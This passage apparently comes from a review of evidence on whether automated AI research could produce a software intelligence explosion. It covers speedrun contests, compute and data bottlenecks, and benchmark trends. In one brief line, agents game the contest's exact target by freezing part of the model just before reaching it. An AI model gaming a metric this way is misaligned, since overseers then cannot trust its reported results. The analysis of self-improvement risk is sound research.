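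Many of the largest gains required little originality. One contestant cut the training time by 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released library. METR attributes about 21-fold of the speed-up to changes it rated shallow or moderate. But contestants kept finding deeper ideas until the end, including a new form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other.

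METR (2026) later estimated the cost of the human work behind these gains, at 150 dollars an hour. Each one percent speed-up cost roughly 200 dollars until about the nineteenth record, and about 2,500 dollars, or 16 hours of work, after that. An invented change took about eight times as much work per percent of speed-up as a borrowed one. The jump in cost fits a sparse search space well, because contestants first used up the ideas that others had already found and then had to search for new ones.

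But improvements then stopped getting harder to find. As the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, doubling efficiency, each further 1% improvement still took about 16 hours. This implies a difficulty exponent close to zero, which would be a much better sign for self-improvement than the returns from chess or the US economy.

There are good reasons not to rely on this finding. The estimate of hours combines two contestants' recollections of six records with an AI model's guesses for the others, and the guesses matched the recollections poorly. METR doubts that the time needed for each improvement would stay flat over a wider range. The two contestants also said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find. If so, the time stayed flat because the people searching got better about as fast as improvements got harder to find.

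The pace of records has also varied, with little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress again from September. Unreported use of AI tools may have contributed to the revival. By April 2026, the organisers had credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a person.

METR rated none of the agents' four records as deep. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR points out that four recent human records chosen at random might look no deeper. The number of attempts the agents needed is also unknown, so these records can't show whether agents are limited to easy improvements.

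### How far spending takes an agent

To test this directly, METR had six AI models work on the contest without human help and compared their results with what people would achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people achieve equal results, and the agent does better than people only on smaller budgets. This measure is related to the time horizon, but it is based on how much a solution improves rather than whether a task succeeds, and it includes the cost of experiments.

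Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. All six started from the 78th record, which trains the model in about 86 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per percent | $2,500 per percent | $10,000 per percent |
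|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The exact horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as the table shows, so the shapes of the curves are more informative. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same extra speed-up, so each further percent cost more. People's gains stayed roughly proportional to their effort. At METR's middle estimate, 10,000 dollars of human work would produce a speed-up of about 4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent from the best agent.

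A horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of human work, less than the week to a month that Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in the spring for well-optimised code. The starting point already contained some improvements made by agents, which left fewer for the new agents to find. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up most of the cost. Cheaper experiments would let an agent reach its limit sooner, but METR doubts they would raise that limit much.

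The agents' choice of experiments helps explain the limit. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them small variations on a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the contest's exact target, for instance by freezing part of the model just before it got there.

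GPT-5.5 also measured where the program was losing time and rebuilt the way it loads data, the change the maintainer liked best. So the agents are not strictly limited to adjusting settings. The test also leaves out people working with agents, who might find improvements that neither would find alone. An agent that kept up with people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. If that were true across all of AI research, METR would consider the research automated by many definitions.

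Larger searches have made more progress in a related contest, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent cut training to 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600 steps, a much larger improvement than the agents had made, although people may have used AI to achieve it.

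In August, Prime Intellect had newer models try to match that record, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. Better models can therefore find improvements that earlier ones missed, as the apple-picking model predicts.

Fable 5 also had diminishing returns. It saved 280 steps on its first day and only 284 more over about the next seven and a half days. It started well behind the human record, so most of these gains were in a range people had already reached. Finding improvements beyond the record may be much harder.

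### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI makes searching easier, discovery should speed up most where many discoveries remain to be made. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used agents to collect public records of discoveries in three areas up to August. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithm optimisation.

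The number of flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. In cURL, a program for transferring data, it rose from nine to 36 by late June. AI companies or their tools are credited with finding many of these flaws. The AI-credited flaws in cURL were less serious on average, with 12 of 15 rated low in severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

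Security flaws seem to be plentiful, so more searching quickly finds more of them. Even a minor new flaw counts as a success, while a new algorithm has to beat the best one so far, which gets harder with each improvement. The boom in finding security flaws is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI companies will run out of ways to improve training.

In mathematics, the number of papers is a poor measure of progress. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, almost doubled between January and July 2026. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of theorems, tables or figures per paper in a broader collection of papers. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more co-authors.

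Lists of open problems are a better test, because mathematicians chose the problems before AI could solve them. METR counted three problems on well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, that AI had helped solve in 2026. It considered this weak evidence and found the shortest lists too sparse to show any trend.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems. Solutions to them became more frequent in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, and again in 2026, when AI produced many of them. METR treats this as very weak evidence too, because it had to infer when problems were solved from the years in which papers were published. The Jacobian result is more informative about what AI can find, because mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and hadn't missed the counterexample for lack of trying. This weakens the idea that AI can only make easy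 discoveries.

By contrast, METR found no clear change of pace in any of the seven series of algorithm records it examined. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 points of playing strength a year since 2013, and AI has so far contributed one speed-up of 0.6 percent. Gurobi, a program for planning problems, became 13 percent faster in its 2022 release but only 0.6 percent faster in 2025. In a contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record by about 23 percent, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

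Large improvements to some algorithms have become rare. Mathematicians use an exponent to describe how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, grows with their size. Between 1969 and 1990, they lowered the best known exponent from 2.81 to 2.38. Six further improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. AI has found faster methods for matrices of particular sizes, but had not lowered the exponent by August.

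A sparse search space would explain the contrast between security and algorithms, but METR lists other possible causes. People have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. In April, Anthropic announced up to $100 million worth of model use for this purpose. Models may also have had more training in some areas than in others, and some records are incomplete.

Secrecy is the most important of these for self-improvement, because AI companies have little reason to publish their best training methods. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system made one part of Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models over 15 percent more efficient at generating text. Anthropic restricts how much some of its public models help with building leading AI systems, so outside contests may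 underestimate what its own staff can do.

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving the best known solution to all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power. This result is hard to explain if improvements are simply rare. But if they were that easy to find everywhere, progress in the public records should have sped up by August. Perhaps the five problems had received less attention than chess programs or training contests, in which case agents can still make quick gains in neglected parts of AI research. How long the easy gains last would then depend on how many neglected parts there are inside AI companies.

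## Whether better algorithms need more compute and data

If AI models take over AI research, research labour could grow much faster than a company's stock of chips. Each researcher, human or AI, would then have less computing power for experiments, and companies rarely adopt a new training method before testing it. Data could also run short, since adding researchers doesn't increase the supply of training data on the internet.

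Past trends can't settle how much this matters, because labour, compute and data all grew together.

### When labour multiplies and chips don't

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Labour can replace some experiments, because a careful researcher can rule out bad ideas in advance or test them on a small model first. But if the only way to judge a method is to train a large model with it, a thousand researchers sharing the same chips may learn little more than a hundred would.

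The standard way to describe this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution,

$$R = \left(s\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $R$ is research effort, $E$ is experimental compute, $L$ is labour and $s$ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The two are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one. At exactly one, the formula becomes $E^{s}L^{1-s}$.

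The table shows how research effort changes when labour multiplies and experimental compute stays the same. Labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.9$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

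With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. After a hundredfold increase in labour, another one percent adds only 0.01 percent to research effort. With an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level. So even if labour and compute are complements, research could speed up greatly before a shortage of chips stops the speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI can replace human researchers completely. If $\sigma$ is above one, it does so as long as the return to research is above one. If $\sigma$ is exactly one, the return multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed one. With a weight of one third, the return has to exceed three, which is higher than most estimates.

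If $\sigma$ is below one, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would speed up even with constant research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and evidence from chips, crops and software suggests that each discovery instead makes the next one harder.

### What four laboratories chose to buy

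To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that keeps its costs down should respond by using more compute per employee, and the better compute can replace labour, the stronger this response should be. In symbols,

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r},$$

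where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with one observation for each company in each year, 27 in all.

The slope came out at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments,

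$$N = x\,\frac{E}{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the compute for training the company's main models. The factor $x$ is larger than one if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

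| Data used | $\sigma$, compute as input | $\sigma$, near-frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. The price per operation was falling, so by that measure companies were shifting towards the cheaper input, as they do when one input can substitute for another. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests they can't do without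 it.

Neither version is reliable enough to settle the question. If the first were right, adding training compute to the calculation wouldn't change the result, but it does. The result also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and one reasonable alternative lowers the elasticity to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

The second version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year at every company, apart from the unknown factor $x$, so the data provide little evidence about what companies do when experiments become scarce. The assumed ratio also conflicts with the estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.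 An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

Both estimates also come from a time when humans did the work and the amount of labour grew two- or threefold a year, so they may not hold for a hundredfold increase in AI labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experts disagree because there is no strong evidence, and they want researchers to run experiments that deliberately vary the inputs.

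The second version does apply to Eth and Davidson's reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and main training runs by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

The remaining way to get more out of the same chips is to raise $x$. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. AI systems that do research might become much better than people at such predictions. How small the tests can be depends on whether a method that helps a small model also helps a large one.

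### Improvements that need scale

Some methods work about equally well at every model size. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use. The benefits of multi-query attention, which saves memory, were not obvious until models grew, because saving memory hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers mostly tested it in 2019. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization as an example of a compute-independent innovation and multi-query attention as an example of a compute-dependent one.

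In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out how common the second kind is. They removed modern features from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features made training less than twice as efficient. The features and the switch from an LSTM together made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so these small-scale gains left most of it unexplained.

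The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. Such a gap widens whenever the new method has a steeper scaling curve. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ with the old method and $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where $C$ is training compute. The efficiency gain is then proportional to

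$$C^{\,1 - a/b}.$$

With made-up exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain eight times larger, even if nobody discovers anything new.

Extrapolating the measured curves to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically, depends on scale. For a model trained with only $10^{16}$ operations, the same innovations might yield a 20-fold gain.

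The extrapolation is very long, so a small error in the slopes changes the total a lot. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, far fewer than the models of 2023. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale up transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the gap did widen within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a single figure for efficiency is misleading.

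The share of progress that depends on scale could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

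### A model in which better algorithms stop helping

The usual model of AI progress multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so that $C = A \times T$, with $C$ now standing for capability. Better algorithms then help just as much when compute stands still. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative,

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Here better algorithms help only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. Once $A$ reaches $T$, the model lacks the compute to benefit from further improvements, and capability stays at $T^2$.

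| Algorithms, $A$ | Compute, $T$ | Capability, $C$ | Measured efficiency, $C/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |

Between the second row and the third, the algorithms become four times better, but capability doesn't change. In the last two rows, the algorithms stay the same, but the company buys more chips and measured efficiency doubles each time. An economist who looked only at capability and compute would conclude that researchers were making rapid progress. If automated researchers then produced many new algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, the economist would expect explosive growth in capability, but capability wouldn't change.

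In practice, many methods do help at a fixed scale. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculated that efficiency would have grown 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, instead of 21,400-fold, if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations. Each doubling would have taken about 13 months instead of seven. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain would have come from one discovery, the transformer.

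The speed of algorithmic progress is the numerator of the return to research, so halving the speed halves the return. A return of 1.4 would drop to 0.7, and automated research would slow down instead of speeding up. Tom Davidson considered such a halving in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) and wrote that it could very plausibly block an explosion.

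### Davidson's reply

Two months later, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thought the effect was probably small. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the methods they used a few months or a year before. The bias is large when researchers scale up training a thousandfold between discovering a method and measuring how much it helps. Compute grows much less in a few months or a year, so it inflates the measured gain much less.

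Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the bias, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only $10^{25}$ operations. If the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match that smaller model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute.

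The return to research depends on the logarithm of the gain, and in this example that logarithm falls by about a quarter rather than by half. This drop could still change the forecast, because the best estimates of the return are close to one, and a return of 1.2 would fall to 0.91.

For this calculation, Davidson asks AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous model's compute, and how much compute the previous methods would need to match that performance. A company whose training runs have tripled in size has enough compute to run such a test. The result would replace a long extrapolation from small LSTMs with a direct measurement on the companies' own models.

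Even this measurement would show only how well the 2026 methods work with 2025 compute, not whether researchers needed the larger experiments of 2026 to discover them. Researchers who can run only small experiments will often discard a method that helps only in large training runs, because it looks unremarkable in small ones. More AI labour does not fix this unless the AI can tell from small tests which methods will work in large runs.

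Cunningham and colleagues give a more hopeful reason why past improvements favoured large training runs. AI companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that get more out of a fixed number. If the number of chips stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on the chips it already had, researchers would look for different methods. Economists call this shift in response to incentives directed technical change. University laboratories already do some research of this kind because they can't afford large training runs.

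The NanoGPT contest lends this some support, since contestants cut the training time of a small model 31-fold without using more chips. But they mostly borrowed ideas from people working on other models, and it is unknown whether a company at the frontier could find as much without outside help. Growing compute may also have kept replenishing the supply of ideas by making new methods worthwhile. If so, an explosion that began with much larger training runs than today's would start with more improvements to find, but the supply would stop being replenished once compute stopped growing.

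### How much progress came from data

When a company needs less compute to reach the same result, the reason may be better training data rather than a better algorithm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much each had contributed. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly documented recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained small models by pairing recipes and collections from different years, using up to $10^{19}$ operations per model.

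The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset contains about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web, with a trained model selecting the most useful pages. Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss because the training texts differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

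For training runs of $10^{19}$ operations, better data increased efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer data helped old recipes about as much as new ones. Together they produced a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The small contribution from recipes fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching to transformers, the largest algorithmic advance of the past decade. They also used too little compute for most scale-dependent improvements to matter. Their result is evidence that recipes have improved small transformers only modestly since 2019, but it doesn't show how much recipes have improved large ones.

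Patel and Han raise this point themselves. Much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible, for instance by keeping the calculations stable or fitting them into memory. An experiment with small models measures almost none of the benefit of such work.

The estimate for data may be biased in the opposite direction. A small model can hold only so much information, so poor text displaces something useful, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still benefit from the good parts. A company that filters too strictly also has to train on the same text many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. The 12-fold gain from data could therefore be much smaller for leading models. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than about threefold, based on another study of historical datasets, although that figure is highly uncertain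 too.

Beren Millidge had argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. His argument also covers data that Patel and Han could not test, which companies make for the later stages of training, such as worked solutions and practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the web is probably a one-time gain, because a company can only find the best pages once. They think material for later training is easier to expand, and that AI could help to make it.

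### Whether AI can make the data

Automated researchers could speed up some work on data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements to text collections are the kind AI can find by trial and error: choose a different filter, train a small model and see whether it does better. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is AI-written text used to train other AI. They think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic data turns out to have limited value.

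In the essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson expects AI to make useful data, though at a higher cost. So far, companies have mostly collected examples of skills that people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best human experts, people can't supply better examples. The AI has to produce them itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly.

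Reinforcement learning already works where answers are easier to check than to find. A model can try a hard problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, even if no person could have solved it. This method works less well for research judgement, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

Today's models have learned the transformer well because people have written an enormous number of explanations, questions and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and one technical report won't be enough as long as models need many examples to learn something. An AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them again on its own inventions. It could write the missing explanations and programs itself, but models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

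Davidson concludes that these problems will slow an explosion but not prevent it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose each improvement takes 17 percent less time than the last. If making data adds 50 percent to the time every improvement takes, each one still takes 17 percent less time than the one before.

The conclusion depends on the extra delay from data staying the same. If data instead adds a further 25 percent to each successive wait, the waits grow by a net 4 percent each time, and progress slows. This may happen because an AI that moves further beyond human knowledge may find its own work harder to check. But Forethought notes that data in many areas has already approached the level of the best human experts, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

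Making data also takes computing power. An AI that thinks for hours to produce one good example uses computing power that the company could have used for experiments, and so does every test of whether the new examples help. Unless AI learns to make good examples with less compute, solving a data shortage this way leaves a company even shorter of computing power.

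## Whether benchmark results show a change of pace

Scarcer ideas, limited experiments and costly data should slow AI progress, while better AI research assistants should speed it up. Benchmark results reflect the sum of these effects. On most measures researchers have examined, progress became two to three times as fast around 2024. There is no clear sign of a second change since then, and the results aren't enough to determine what caused the first.

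### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit any past trend closely, so a good fit is weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead judges curves by how well they predict later results. It covers four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

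Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest is a straight line, which represents steady progress (for the time horizon, a constant doubling time). Another has two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third is a line that can change slope once, at whatever date fits best. The other five represent continuous acceleration, from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

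For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the end of the data. The curve with the smallest average error ranked first. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of a daily series, would change which curve ranked first. Any other curve that ranked first in at least 5 percent of these reruns also counted as one of the best.

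The two separate lines predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so the test can't establish an exact growth rate. The test was also poorly suited to detecting a plateau, because all five smooth curves represented acceleration.

Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. This may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

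The three metrics on which progress sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less or not at all.

### A jump and a steeper slope

A new method can raise every later model's score by a fixed amount, or it can make scores rise faster from then on. Epoch AI's two lines allow for both. If $t$ is the time since reasoning models arrived, they amount to

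$$y = a + bt + R\,(c + dt),$$

where $y$ is the score and $R$ is one for a reasoning model and zero for any other. The number $c$ is the one-off jump and $d$ is the change in slope.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index has been rising by eight points a year. If it jumps by eight points and then continues at the old rate, it will have gained 16 points after one year and 24 after two. If its rate doubles to 16 points a year instead, it will also have gained 16 points after one year, but 32 after two.

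Epoch AI found that benchmark results had both jumped and begun improving two to three times as fast. By then, reasoning models had existed for about 19 months, long enough that a jump alone was unlikely to explain the results.

The date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the ECI placed it in the spring of 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first of these reasoning models, until that September. Few models set new records in any one year, so the best-fitting date can easily be several months off. The label "reasoning model" also covers other changes made at about the same time, such as using more computing power for each answer.

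### Doubling times since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time for recent models fell to about four months.

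*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
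|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 | Recent models | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The faster pace has lasted. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. A year at the old pace, doubling every seven months, would have raised the longest horizon to 16 hours, and a year of doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it to 50. It has reached a working week, which is much closer to 50 hours.

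But the drop in doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 is too small to count as a further acceleration. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by up to 10 percent, which is about the size of that drop.

The horizons are far less certain than their growth. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error barely affects the doubling time because it shifts early and late models alike. An error that grows with task length would affect it more. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizon has grown faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without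 more data from METR.

A doubling of the time horizon may also be a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with the time the tasks took humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

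GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025, so some of the growth between them was easier than it looked. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid doubling since then, because the leading models were already past it.

### Why an exponential and an S-curve look alike

Progress towards a fixed ceiling often follows an S-curve. If $h$ is the horizon, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the initial growth rate, the standard version has a growth rate of

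$$\frac{\dot{h}}{h} = r\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right).$$

The growth rate barely falls while the horizon is far below the ceiling. The table gives the doubling time along a curve that starts out doubling every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |

The horizon takes about 14 months to grow from 1 to 10 percent of the ceiling, and its doubling time lengthens by only a tenth over that period. Someone measuring the horizon during those months would almost certainly call its growth exponential. METR declined to fit an S-curve partly because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly presents four statistical models that fit the time-horizon data equally well but give very different forecasts.

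In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau might be near. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. After that date, the fitted horizon gains fewer hours each month than the month before.

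The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few models with long horizons dominated the result. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight at two minutes as at two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They describe a plateau as a plausible alternative and do not rule out continued exponential growth.

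Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. If that point came in June 2025, when leading models had horizons of around two hours, the ceiling would be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the low end of its uncertainty range, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, a working week, is about ten times the ceiling.

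Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to pass its own in June 2026. This forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The horizon continued to double, so this plateau did not appear when predicted either.

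The theory behind the second model has held up better than its dates. Suppose that capability is the product of $k$ technologies that mature one after another, $f(x) = \prod_i \sigma(x - i\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-curve that rises from zero to one and $\alpha$ is the time between their inflection points. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\bigr].$$

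Each term is close to one before its technology matures and close to zero afterwards, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that still have room to improve. With three technologies, it falls from three to two, then one, then zero. Growth stays exponential only if a new technology arrives whenever an old one matures. Reasoning may have been one such technology, arriving in 2024. Since then, either reasoning has had more room to improve than Ge and colleagues estimated, or another technology has arrived. We can't determine which by fitting curves, nor can we predict the next new technology that way.

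### When models outgrow the tests

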